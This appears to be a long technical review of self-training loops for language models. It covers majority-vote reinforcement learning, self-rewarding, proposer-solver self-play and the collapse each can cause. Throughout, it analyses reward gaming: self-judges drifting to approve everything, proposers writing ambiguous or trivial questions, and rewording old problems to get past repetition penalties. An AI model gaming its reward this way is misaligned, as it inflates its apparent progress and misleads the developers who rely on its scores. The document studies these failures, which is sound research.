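Suppose a model gives answer A to a question 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and B is correct. For simplicity, each answer's reward is its probability, the chance that another sample agrees with it. Each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(reward/0.2), then rescales the three results to total 100%. This update maximizes the average reward minus 0.2 times the KL divergence from the previous round's model.

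In the first round, the multipliers are about 12.2 for A, 4.5 for B and 2.7 for C.

| Answer | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 50% | 76% | 98.6% |
| B (correct) | 30% | 17% | 1.1% |
| C (wrong) | 20% | 7% | 0.3% |

A's lead over B grows faster the larger it is. A is 1.7 times as likely as B at the start, 4.5 times as likely after one round, and 89 times as likely after two. Before training, 32 samples would almost certainly include B. After two rounds the chance is about 30%, and after a third it is below 1%. Tying the KL penalty to the original model instead of the previous round's model barely helps at this strength, because A's probability still settles at about 99.3%.

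If A had been the correct answer, the same two rounds would have raised accuracy from 50% to 98.6%. This is the basic idea of the "sharpening" account of self-improvement. Training shifts probability toward the answers the model already gives most often, so a single sample becomes about as reliable as a majority vote among many. The model becomes more reliable without learning anything new, which fits the earlier point that a closed loop can make knowledge easier to use but cannot add facts.

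Sharpening therefore helps on questions where the majority is right and hurts where it is wrong. More votes do not change this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analysed questions with two possible answers and separated two sources of wrong labels. The answer that the model gives most often in the long run may be wrong, or a finite sample may happen to miss that answer. If a single sample is correct with probability *ρ*, the chance that *m* samples miss the long-run majority is at most

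exp(−2*m*(*ρ* − ½)²),

which soon becomes negligible as *m* grows. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time gets the correct label from 79% of 15-sample votes and about 95% of 65-sample votes. A model that is right 40% of the time gets it from 21% of the smaller votes and only about 5% of the larger ones. Without outside information, a confident wrong majority looks the same as a confident right one.

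### What the guarantees for self-rewarding cover

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, early 2026) offers theoretical guarantees for repeated rounds of this kind of training. In its setup, the reward for a response is the log of the probability the model assigns to it. Each round trains the model on *n* pairs of its own responses and penalizes distance from the previous version.

They measure the quality of the starting model by *κ*₀, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely response. If that response always has a probability of 50%, *κ*₀ is 2, and if the model spreads its probability almost evenly over a million responses, *κ*₀ is about a million. They prove that one round cannot reliably sharpen such a diffuse model unless *n* is large compared with *κ*₀.

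Their main theorem covers *T* rounds. It bounds the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own top response a probability of 1 − *δ* or less. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, that share is at most

(1 / (*γδ*√*n*)) · [ 1/√*c* + √*κ*₀ / (1 + √(*nc*))^((*T*−1)/2) ].

Here *c* is the top response's lowest probability on any prompt in any round, and *γ* is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top response and the runner-up. The theorem assumes both are above zero and the model class contains the ideal result of the update.

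The formula supports a weaker conclusion than Fu and colleagues draw from it. They conclude that repetition overcomes a poor start, because the term with *κ*₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. But *c* also covers round zero, so *κ*₀ can't exceed 1/*c*. The second term in the brackets is therefore never larger than the first, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound. The theorem also doesn't depend on whether the top response is correct, so the model that puts 98.6% on answer A counts as a success.

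### How much exploration would prevent collapse

A natural remedy is to add exploration, which is any training term that keeps probability spread over several answers. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) calculated how much would be enough for a single question with *n* possible answers. The reward is the same as in the example above, the chance that another sample agrees. A smoothing term of strength *c* (unrelated to Fu's *c*) pulls the probabilities toward the uniform distribution, in which every answer is equally likely.

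They prove that there are two boundaries:

- If *c* is below 1/*n*, then from almost any starting point the model commits to one answer, and that answer is the one that was most likely at the start.
- If *c* is above *n*/(4(*n* − 1)), the model always ends at the uniform distribution.
- Between these values, the starting probabilities decide whether it commits or spreads out.

For ten possible answers, the boundaries are 0.1 and about 0.28. Smoothing therefore works poorly, because the model gets stuck on its first guess if there is too little smoothing and guesses at random if there is enough to rule out collapse.

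The closed-form boundaries apply to the agreement reward. TTRL uses a different rule, which gives the majority answer 1 and every other answer 0, and Hwang and Hwang computed its boundaries numerically, assuming one leading answer and equally likely alternatives. With ten answers and groups of 16 samples, the boundaries are 0.36 and 0.77, compared with 0.09 and 0.24 for the agreement reward at the same group size. TTRL's usual KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, is far too weak to act as exploration, though the comparison is rough because the penalty pulls toward the original model instead of the uniform distribution.

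More exploration cannot correct a wrong majority either, as long as it treats all answers alike. Suppose answer B is less probable than answer A but is catching up. Before B can overtake A, the two must become equally probable. A rule that treats all answers alike then gives them the same update, so they stay equal. Exploration can keep B among the samples, but B can overtake A only if something treats correct and incorrect answers differently. In this analysis, raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, does even less, because it changes how fast the model collapses but not whether it does.

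Hwang and Hwang also studied a bonus for rare answers. If *k* of 8 samples share an answer, each of those samples gets an extra *b* · ln(8/*k*). Suppose seven samples agree and one differs. The seven get 1 + *b* · ln(8/7) each, and the eighth gets *b* · ln 8. The eighth gets more when *b* · ln 7 > 1, or *b* is above about 0.51. This threshold applies if the bonus is added before GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Without the bonus, that standard deviation is about 0.33 in this group, so the division triples the weight of the vote. A bonus added afterwards is not scaled up, so it must be about three times as large to reverse a collapse.

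They tested the prediction with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half. Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems they tracked for collapse had collapsed onto one answer after 200 steps. That share was at most 2% with a bonus of *b* = 0.6 applied before the division, and 62% to 77% with the same bonus applied after it.

The bonus prevented collapse but also most of the gain in pass@1, which rose from 35.4% before training to 36.5% with the bonus and 48.1% without it. Pass@32 was 71.0% with the bonus and 56.1% without it. The 48.1% is close to the value expected from sharpening when half of the initial majorities are right. Hwang and Hwang then had a separate reward model pick the best of 32 solutions. Its picks were 56.9% accurate with the bonus and 52.6% without it, but 60.3% accurate when the solutions came from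 the untrained model, so neither kind of training was worthwhile on these problems when a good selector was available.

### From one question to thousands

A language model answers every question with the same weights, which allows a shortcut that the single-question theory leaves out. If the model gives the same final answer to every question, its samples always agree and it earns the full reward.

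*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) compared training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward to the same training with true answers. The majority-vote runs sampled 32 solutions for each of 16 problems per step. Accuracy was measured on three separate sets of competition problems. Whether the model trained on 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset or on 919 older AIME problems, its peak accuracy was about the same with majority votes as with true answers. The majority-vote peak was roughly double the starting accuracy.

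On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, training on majority-vote answers at first kept pace with training on true answers. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final accuracy that true answers produced, and then collapsed. Training on true answers kept improving accuracy gradually. As the majority-vote model's accuracy fell, its reward and its KL divergence from the original model both jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer for every problem. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data led to a similar collapse.

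Training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 did not cause this. The model's votes on each problem soon became unanimous, so the updates had nothing left to reinforce. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a large dataset is riskier because it keeps supplying new problems on which the model can still increase its agreement with itself.

Another experiment by Shafayat and colleagues bears on whether degradation comes from the missing check or the recursion. They stored the original model's majority votes and used them as fixed labels throughout training. These labels had no external check, and many were presumably wrong, yet training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as the best point of the ordinary run. By contrast, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, let the labels change with the model, but used true answers to remove the wrong ones. Training was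 also stable in this experiment, which used three Qwen3 models. When the wrong labels stayed in, label accuracy fell steadily and performance then dropped sharply.

These experiments suggest that collapse needs both wrong labels and a loop in which the model keeps producing new labels, since removing either one prevented it. Further training alone doesn't explain the collapse, because the comparison runs trained the same models on the same problems with true answers and didn't collapse. However, a model that learned the fixed labels perfectly would only match the original model's majority vote, including its errors.

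### Correct answers that disappear during training

A model's average score can rise even as it loses the ability to solve some problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked each problem during TTRL. Overall, 44.5% of problems were solvable from the start and stayed that way, 21.6% went from correct to incorrect, and only 0.7% were newly learned.

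The damage depended heavily on the model. On MATH-500, these were the shares at the end of training:

| Model | Degraded | Newly learned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Lin and colleagues looked back at the problems the Llama model ended up getting wrong. Early in training, the correct answer won the vote on these problems nearly 58% of the time. By the final third of training, it almost never won. They call the early period, when the correct answer is still common enough to win, the correct-answer extinction window.

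A possible warning sign is the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. It can be computed without labels. It rises while no answer dominates and falls once one does, before accuracy visibly declines. But it falls whether the dominant answer is right or wrong, so a drop is a reason to look more closely but doesn't identify which problems have gone wrong.

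The single-question theory does not fully explain these results. In Hwang and Hwang's model, an answer that leads at the start wins when exploration is weak. If correct answers led and still lost, something else must have overturned them, such as sampling noise or updates on other problems that share the same weights. Hwang and Hwang saw such interference between questions when they trained a model to answer each of 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter. The model's answers to most of the questions drifted to the same letter, and some switched letters after they had already collapsed to one.

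It is uncertain how much the Llama model degraded. Lin and colleagues put the share of degraded problems at 53.8% in one place and 60.2% in another. They also report that accuracy on those problems fell by an average of 63 percentage points, which should have lowered the overall score by about 34 points. Yet they report that pass@1 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Perhaps the scores come from different points in training. The contrast between models is more convincing than the exact share for any one model.

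### When the model also approves its own answers

When a majority vote determines the reward, a model can raise its reward only by changing its answers. A model that grades its own work, like the self-judging systems described earlier, can also raise its reward by grading more generously.

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, studied this using Command R7B, a small model from Cohere. Each prompt comes with a checklist. If a prompt asks for a poem of twelve lines, all in lower case, without the word "moon", the checklist has three items. The model writes several responses and judges each one against every item on the checklist. The reward is the share of items it approves, so a poem gets 2/3 if the model approves two of the three. The model uses the same weights to write and to judge, and training updates both abilities at once.

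Dash and colleagues checked whether the responses were improving by using IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check. Without safeguards, the score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps, while the model's own reward went up. They call this "always-yes collapse" because the judge drifts toward approving every item of every response.

They give two reasons for the drift. First, the judge shares the writer's biases, so it is most likely to be overconfident about the mistakes the writer tends to make. Second, better writing and more lenient judging both raise the reward, so the update reinforces both.

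A comparison with fixed judges shows how much the second reason matters. With a frozen copy of the original model as the judge, the IFEval score was 73.8% after 200 steps, almost exactly where it began. With separate OpenAI models as judges, the score reached 82.4% (20 billion parameters) and 84.0% (120 billion parameters) in the same number of steps. The comparison isn't exact because the unsafeguarded run lasted twice as long, but the score seems to stagnate when a poor judge stays fixed and decline when the judge changes with the model.

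Dash and colleagues then added safeguards. They also trained the model as a judge, using examples with known labels and its own recent responses. A recent response was labelled only when the model's repeated judgments clearly favored one label. A penalty discouraged "yes" votes on responses that had failed at least one item. The best version reached 77.0% on IFEval, a gain of about three points. All the safeguarded runs lasted only 100 steps, so they don't show whether the safeguards would still work at step 400. The known labels are also an external check on the judge, even though the method is called self-verification.

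### Repairs

Some methods make collapse less likely without adding labels to the training data. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so a small labelled sample (1% of DAPO) was enough to decide when to stop training. They also trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, where the model's majority answer is more often right. Accuracy didn't collapse even after three passes through the data, and it came close to the accuracy reached by training on the full set with true answers. Choosing the easy problems by how strongly the model's answers agreed worked as well as choosing them with true answers.

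Lin and colleagues used the flip rate in a method called TTRL-Guard. It lowers the reward while a problem's majority answer keeps changing, gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes, and skips many of the updates on problems where a contested answer has become the majority. On the Llama model, it reduced the degraded share from 60.2% to 28.0% and raised the average score on four tests from 24.1% to 29.2%. The method needs tuning for each dataset, and Lin and colleagues expect it to work best when the model's initial accuracy is roughly 30% to 70%.

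Another approach is to take the label from somewhere other than the current model's answers to the same question. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of doing this. In version I, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rephrases each question, and the majority answer to one wording becomes the label for the other. In version II, the label is the majority answer from a slowly changing teacher, whose weights are a running average of the model's own. Each step mixes about 1% of the current weights into that average at first, and almost none by the end.

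The table shows pass@1 for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and AMC is a competition for secondary-school students.

| Source of the labels | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.2% | 71.2% | 21.1% |
| Current model's majority | 64.1% | 73.4% | 40.8% |
| Rephrased questions (version I) | 75.9% | 73.8% | 43.8% |
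| Slow teacher (version II) | 91.9% | 77.8% | 48.5% |
| True answers | 85.1% | 83.6% | 52.9% |

The slow teacher's labels even outperformed true answers on GSM8K, though not on the harder tests. Rephrasing still led to collapse on this dataset, which makes sense because both wordings go to the same current model, and a model that gives one answer to everything will also agree with itself across wordings. The slow teacher interrupts this feedback more effectively, much as fixed labels do. But its labels still come from the model's own history, so it cannot detect an error the model has made from the beginning.

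Tool verification brings in outside evidence. In the method of Liao and colleagues, a language model turns each solution into a short Python program, an interpreter runs it, and the solution gets extra votes if its answer matches the output. In the earlier example, if every B solution passed the check, no A solution did, and a verified vote counted as two, B would win by 60 votes to 50. The extra votes break the symmetry that prevents exploration from correcting a wrong majority.

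The improvement over plain TTRL was modest and mostly on hard problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500, where scores varied by more than three points between runs. The interpreter guarantees only that the program ran correctly. If the language model repeats the solution's misreading of the problem, the program will confirm the wrong answer.

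Labelling a few problems with their true answers can also help a lot, if they are the right problems. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang and colleagues measure the value of a label by how much it would change the advantages in the update. Suppose five of eight samples agree on a wrong answer. If the other three are correct, the true label reverses every advantage, so the update favours the correct answer. If all eight are wrong, the true label makes every advantage zero, so the update no longer reinforces the wrong answer but doesn't favour the correct one either.

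Calculating this value requires the label, so their method, CARE, trains two small classifiers to estimate it from the model's internal activations, the spread of its answers and their length. CARE gets labels for the most valuable problems, keeps the majority vote where that looks reliable, and drops the rest. With labels for 20% of the problems, it consistently outperformed TTRL on mathematics and logic and closed much of the gap to training with all the labels. The choice of problems mattered. In a preliminary experiment, training still collapsed when the researchers used the same labelling budget on randomly chosen errors.

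## How self-made training tasks become trivial, repetitive or ambiguous

The majority-vote experiments used questions from existing collections, and nearly all of those questions have one definite answer. When the model also writes the questions, some may have no definite answer or be useless for training. As the proposer, the model learns to write whatever earns its reward, and nobody has found a formula that rewards only good questions.

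### Why proposers aim for a 50% success rate

Most systems reward the proposer for difficulty. GRPO learns nothing from a question that the solver always or never gets right. If the solver succeeds with probability *p*, the variance of its reward is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = ½. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, justify aiming for this point with a result from earlier work. The KL divergence between the current solver and the best possible one is at least

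*p*(1 − *p*) / (2*β*²),

where *β* is a constant that controls how strongly training favours spread-out answers. A question with a 50% success rate therefore guarantees the most room for improvement. This is only a lower bound, so a harder question might still have more to teach.

Some direct evidence supports the 50% target. In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with four different proposer rewards and averaged its scores on mathematics and general reasoning tests. The untrained model averaged 35.8.

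| Proposer's reward | Highest when | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minus the success rate (Absolute Zero's rule) | the solver almost always fails | 40.7 |
| 1 if the solver sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails | anywhere between the extremes | 41.4 |
| R-Zero's rule | half the answers match the most common one | 43.6 |
| Variance of correctness | half the answers are correct | 44.9 |

R-Zero's rule differs from the variance rule because R-Zero has no correct answers to check against. It samples ten answers, calculates the share *p̂* that match the most common one, and gives the proposer a reward of 1 − 2|*p̂* − ½|.

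A proposer can therefore earn the reward for difficulty by writing an ambiguous problem. For example, it might write: "Anna has two more apples than Ben and Carl, who have three and four. How many does Anna have?" If the solver answers 9 five times (two more than both together) and 6 five times (two more than the larger number), *p̂* is ½ and the proposer earns the full reward. A hard but clear problem that the solver gets right half the time earns the same reward.

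Tasks can also become trivial. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) report that the proposer in Zhao and colleagues' Absolute Zero tended to write programs that return their input unchanged. The proposer earns nothing for a task that the solver always gets right, but if every task in a batch is this easy, they all earn zero and the update doesn't push the proposer toward anything better.

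### R-Zero's early gain and later decline

R-Zero starts with two copies of one base model, a proposer and a solver. In each round, the proposer first trains for five steps while the solver stays frozen. The proposer then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, and a question enters the training set only if three to seven of the ten answers match that label. The solver then trains on these questions for 15 steps, with a reward of 1 for matching the label.

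The rule that admits questions is a data gate, which is separate from the reward. In R-Zero, both depend on the solver's own votes, so neither has an external check. Huang and colleagues used outside models afterwards to check how many labels were correct. The table shows the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks after each round, along with label accuracy as judged by Google's Gemini.

| Model | Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
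|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | Score | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| | Correct labels | – | 70.6% | 53.4% | 50.8% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Score | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 |
| | Correct labels | – | 69.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Score | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |
| | Correct labels | – | 71.0% | 56.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% |

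Most of the gain came in the first round, and larger models declined later. All three models still scored higher after four rounds than at the start.

The figures for label accuracy are uncertain because they vary with the model used as the judge. With GPT-4o as the judge and 200 questions per round, Huang and colleagues found that 79%, 69% and 63% of labels were correct in the first three rounds, well above the figures with Gemini as the judge for a model of the same size. Either way, the labels are checked only against another model's answers, which may be wrong, and an ambiguous question has no true answer. Accuracy fell across the rounds with both judges.

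The decline follows from how the loop selects questions. As the solver improves, its sampled answers agree on more questions, and the gate removes those questions. This leaves the questions on which its answers still disagree, where the majority answer is least reliable. The solver from round 1 matched GPT-4o on 59% of the first round's questions but only 47% of the third round's. Huang and colleagues attribute this drop to rising difficulty, but rising ambiguity would also produce it.

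They also argue that wrong labels are not the main cause of the decline. The 0.6B model peaked when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model was still improving at 48.8%, so no single level of label accuracy triggers the drop. They suspect the main cause is a loss of diversity from training only on self-made data.

I don't find the comparison convincing as it stands. The 0.6B model lost only a quarter of a point in round 2. Its clear drop came in round 3, when 50.8% of labels were correct, and the 4B model's came in round 4, when 42.2% were. Label accuracy at the two drops therefore differed by about nine points, not 22, so wrong labels remain a plausible main cause.

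Huang and colleagues also tried using one set of weights for both roles. Label accuracy was lower from the start than with separate weights, and it fell from 63.4% to 32.6% in three rounds. The score peaked at 47.31 after the first round and ended at 43.89 after the fourth. The researchers suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

### Old problems in new words

To discourage repetition, R-Zero groups the questions in a batch by BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share, and penalizes each question in proportion to the size of its group. Without the penalty, the 4B model scored 45.76 instead of 49.07.

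Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, identified two ways the proposer can get around the repetition penalty. The penalty covers only the current batch, so the proposer can return to questions from earlier rounds. It also compares wording, so the proposer can repeat a problem with a new story. One question might ask how many chickens and rabbits have 35 heads and 94 legs, and another how many motorcycles and cars make up 20 vehicles with 56 wheels. The questions share few words, but both require the same pair of equations with different numbers.

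Li and colleagues found that R-Zero's repetition penalty fell during training while actual repetition rose. GPT-4o compared each new question with the three nearest earlier ones and judged 71% of the new questions to be duplicates at first and 84% later.

R-Diverse compares questions by solution method instead of by wording. A separate coding model turns each question into a short Python function with neutral variable names. An encoder then converts the function into a vector, so questions with similar solutions get similar vectors. The system stores the vectors from all earlier rounds and penalizes a new question if its vector is too close to any one of them, or too close to them on average. Stored questions also make up 30% of the solver's training data, to limit forgetting.

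With Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Diverse improved in all five rounds and reached 52.6 on the mathematics benchmarks. R-Zero peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth, losing nearly all its gain. With the 8B model, R-Diverse scored 56.5 in the fifth round and R-Zero scored 53.1. The share of duplicate questions fell from 59% to 53%, so more than half of R-Diverse's questions still repeated earlier ones.

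| Version of R-Diverse (4B) | Mathematics score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 52.59 |
| Without stored questions in the solver's training | 51.18 |
| Without comparing solution methods | 50.50 |
| Without any use of earlier rounds | 49.62 |

Since R-Diverse still takes its labels from majority votes, these results support the view that repetition contributed to R-Zero's decline. They don't rule out wrong labels as another cause, because R-Diverse reuses stored questions with their labels from earlier rounds. If those labels are more accurate than later ones, as they were in R-Zero, reusing them also reduces the share of wrong labels in the training data.

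*OCNR* takes a similar approach with a learned detector. The detector trains on problems the solver has already practised, and compares problems by the solver's internal representations of them rather than their wording. The proposer loses reward for problems the detector recognizes. According to the paper's lay summary, this prevents the decline on mathematics and coding benchmarks and allows improvement over many more rounds.

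A novelty reward can't tell whether a question makes sense, though. An ambiguous question can be entirely new.

### Seven combinations of reward and gate

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested what happens when ambiguous tasks enter the training pool. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict what a Python program prints. One model proposes programs and predicts their outputs, and they varied three parts of the loop:

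- The solver's reward is either grounded, paying for answers that match Python's output, or intrinsic, paying each answer according to the share of 16 samples that agree with it.
- The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate. The grounded version measures success against Python's output, and the intrinsic version against the output that the proposer itself claimed.
- The data gate is either on or off. When it is on, Python runs each program twice, and the task enters the pool only if both runs succeed and give the same output. When it is off, any response that the system can parse gets in.

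They ran seven of the eight possible combinations. The untrained model's accuracy was about 14% on the Python task and 53% on a control task.

| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python accuracy | Control accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 71% | 61% |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | On | 67% | 63% |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | On | 67% | 60% |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
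| Intrinsic | Grounded | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

The model learned in every Python run with the gate on, even the one in which neither reward used Python's output. Its score fell almost to zero in every Python run when the gate was off. Scores for predicting a program's input and for writing code followed the same pattern.

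The runs with intrinsic solver rewards failed the same way majority-vote training does. The answers became unanimous and wrong, and within about 200 steps the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy had nearly reached its maximum of 1.

The grounded solvers instead failed because the pool filled with programs whose output changes from run to run. For example, a program that converts a set of words into a list can print them in a different order each time. If Python recorded one order as the correct output, the solver earns nothing for predicting another, equally possible order. The reward is accurate for that one run, but the solver has no stable answer to learn.

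Pu and colleagues separated these two explanations with a control task in a small language they wrote, which has 15 operators, such as addition, maximum and if-then-else, and two whole-number inputs. Every valid expression has exactly one whole-number result, so ambiguous outputs are impossible, and the model cannot have seen the language during its original training. Without the gate, grounded solvers stayed near the baseline, while intrinsic solvers still fell well below it. Ambiguous tasks therefore explain the grounded solvers' failures in Python, but intrinsic solvers fail even when no tasks are ambiguous.

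The gains on the control task are less certain. The test had 150 problems, so chance alone moves a score by about four points, and the gated runs finished only seven to ten points above the baseline.

### Does a grounded proposer speed up collapse?

With the gate off and an intrinsic solver, the Python run collapsed faster when the proposer's reward was grounded. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. In their account, a grounded proposer learns to write clean, well-structured programs on which the solver's samples easily agree. Because the solver's reward depends only on agreement, it reaches unanimous wrong answers sooner.

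The evidence for this is weak because it rests on the speed of two Python runs that both ended below 1%. On the control task, the run with the grounded proposer finished at 38% and the one with the intrinsic proposer at 18%, the opposite of what we would expect from a general effect. The explanation also conflicts with another claim by Pu and colleagues, that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. Both claims could be true at different stages of training, but the researchers didn't test that.

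### How much leakage the loop tolerates

Pu and colleagues also tested a leaky gate. With both rewards intrinsic, it admitted every valid program and a fraction *ε* of those that failed the check. The share of bad tasks in the pool depends on both *ε* and how many proposals fail. If half of all proposals fail, about one admitted task in 21 is bad with a 5% leak, and about two in seven with a 40% leak.

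At a 5% leak, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the validation set for output prediction fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Output-prediction accuracy was still 65.1% at a 20% leak, then fell to 0.4% at 40%. A broader validation average hid the damage even longer. At a 40% leak it was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%, although it had reached 61.9% with a strict gate.

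The training gap is therefore an early warning of collapse, but developers need Python's outputs to compute it. In a loop with no external check, they would see only the agreement reward, which rises as the model collapses.

In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. By step 450, accuracy was 42.0%, compared with 67.4% under a strict gate. They conclude that relaxing the gate doesn't help even after training has stabilized. But a 5% leak from the start had done almost no harm to validation accuracy. It is hard to see why the same leak would be worse later, so differences between runs may account for some of these results.

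### The gate is an external check

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate keeps training stable whatever the reward, and that no reward can do so without the gate. They present this as evidence that the choice of data matters more than the reward.

Their gate, however, runs each program twice in Python, which is an external check even when both rewards ignore the program's output. The check shows whether a task has a stable answer without giving the answer. The run with intrinsic rewards and the gate on therefore shows how much a small amount of outside information can help, with 67% accuracy instead of 0.7%. The result doesn't show that a loop can be stable with no external check. The only runs close to that condition had intrinsic rewards and no gate, and they collapsed on both tasks.

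R-Zero has no comparable check. It filters problems by how many of the solver's answers agree, and a word problem can't be run twice, as a program can, to see whether it has one answer.

A gate also isn't always enough to prevent collapse in majority-vote training. Shafayat and colleagues took their questions from curated mathematics datasets, so the questions had definite answers before training began, but the majority-vote runs on the harder dataset still collapsed. Those runs peaked after 400 to 600 steps of 16 problems each. Pu and colleagues trained for at most 700 steps of eight problems each, so their gated runs may have ended before a similar collapse could appear.

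A strict gate also does not keep tasks interesting. Late in the gated training, fewer than 1% of proposed tasks entered the pool, mainly because so few were still at a suitable difficulty. With grounded rewards, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, improved more slowly on stored tasks until about step 440, and then stopped improving.

### Learnable information

Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that such loops stall because each round produces more data without more for the model to learn. To make this precise, they imagine a model *P* that has to compress the data *X* under fixed limits on its size and computing time. The best such model, *P*\*, minimizes

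|*P*| + E[log 1/*P*(*X*)].

The first term is the length of the model's description, and the second is the number of bits needed to encode everything the model still can't predict. They call |*P*\*| the learnable information in the data, following earlier work that named it epiplexity. A million zeros contain almost none because a tiny model predicts them perfectly, and a million coin flips contain almost none because no model can predict them. A long list of worked multiplications contains more, since there is a procedure to learn. The amount depends on the learner, because a larger model may be able to use a pattern in what a small model treats as noise.

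In practice, they estimate it from training:

Σ [log 1/*P*ᵢ(*Z*ᵢ) − log 1/*P*_M(*Z*ᵢ)].

Here *P*ᵢ is the model just before it first sees token *Z*ᵢ, and *P*_M is the model after training. If encoding a token takes 6 bits under *P*ᵢ and 2 bits under *P*_M, that token adds 4 bits to the total.

This is one way to quantify what the "no new information" objection leaves out.

Liu, Qi and colleagues measured learnable information in two small experiments with the three task types of Absolute Zero. In the first, tasks that ask for a program contained much more of it than tasks that ask for an input or an output. Stronger proposers produced more of it. Larger solvers found more up to a point and then less, and the researchers attribute this decline to memorization. In the second experiment, learnable information fluctuated sharply during self-play instead of rising, while the solver got worse and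 the proposer's problems became less varied.

Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that lasting improvement requires learnable information to rise from round to round, and that three design changes would achieve this: letting the proposer and verifier improve along with the solver, giving the model more capacity over time, and having it look for outside information. They didn't build such a system or show that raising the measure makes self-play last longer. The fluctuations could be a result of the loop failing instead of the cause. The finding about larger solvers also complicates the advice to add capacity. Liu, Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't replace accuracy, since a model can learn structure that is useless for the task.

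### Tasks from documents

The advice to use information from outside the model has the most experimental support. In SPICE, one model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer reads a document, writes a question about it and takes the answer from the text, and the solver has to answer without seeing the document. The proposer therefore doesn't have to rely on its own memory for facts, and each new document gives it material for new questions.

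The collection held 20,000 documents on mathematics and general subjects. At step 50, the proposer used a passage about the solar system to generate a question about the Moon's diameter. At step 480, it used the same passage to generate a question about how far a planet must be from its star for a moon of a given size and distance to produce perfect eclipses.

To check whether both roles were improving, Liu, Jin and colleagues also froze each one in turn at step 200 and paired it with later versions of the other. The frozen solver's success rate fell from 55% to 35% on later proposers' questions, and later solvers' success rate on the frozen proposer's questions rose from 55% to 85%.

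| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 35.8 |
| R-Zero | 39.5 |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7 |
| Solver only, with a fixed 32-billion-parameter proposer | 43.0 |
| SPICE | 44.9 |

SPICE also scored highest with three other base models, which gained between 5.7 and 11.9 points. In a direct test, removing the documents lowered the score from 43.9 to 40.7, so they account for about 40% of the improvement in that comparison.

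A document is a weaker check than a code interpreter. The text comes from outside, but the model decides what to ask and which part of the text is the answer. If the model misreads a passage, the solver earns a reward for giving the same wrong answer.

### Realistic bugs for code repair

Even a reliable external check on answers doesn't keep tasks realistic. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026), a generator inserts a bug into a working program and a fixer repairs it. Unit tests confirm that the bug breaks the program and that the repair works. They don't check whether a programmer would ever make such a mistake, so the generator can drift toward strange bugs that make the tests fail.

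The remedy is a small reference set of bugs from the same sources as those the fixer will later face. It contains bugs written by people, bugs written by language models, and model-written bugs that people edited. The generator gets a higher reward for bugs whose code resembles the reference set, and the fixer also trains on the reference bugs.

Compared with ordinary self-play, this raised the average repair rate by 7.0 percentage points. The rate doubled from about 11% to 22% on bugs written by language models and rose 3.4 points, from about 48% to 51%, on human-made bugs. Part of the gain probably came from practice on the same kinds of bugs as the test, since the reference set and the test drew on the same sources.

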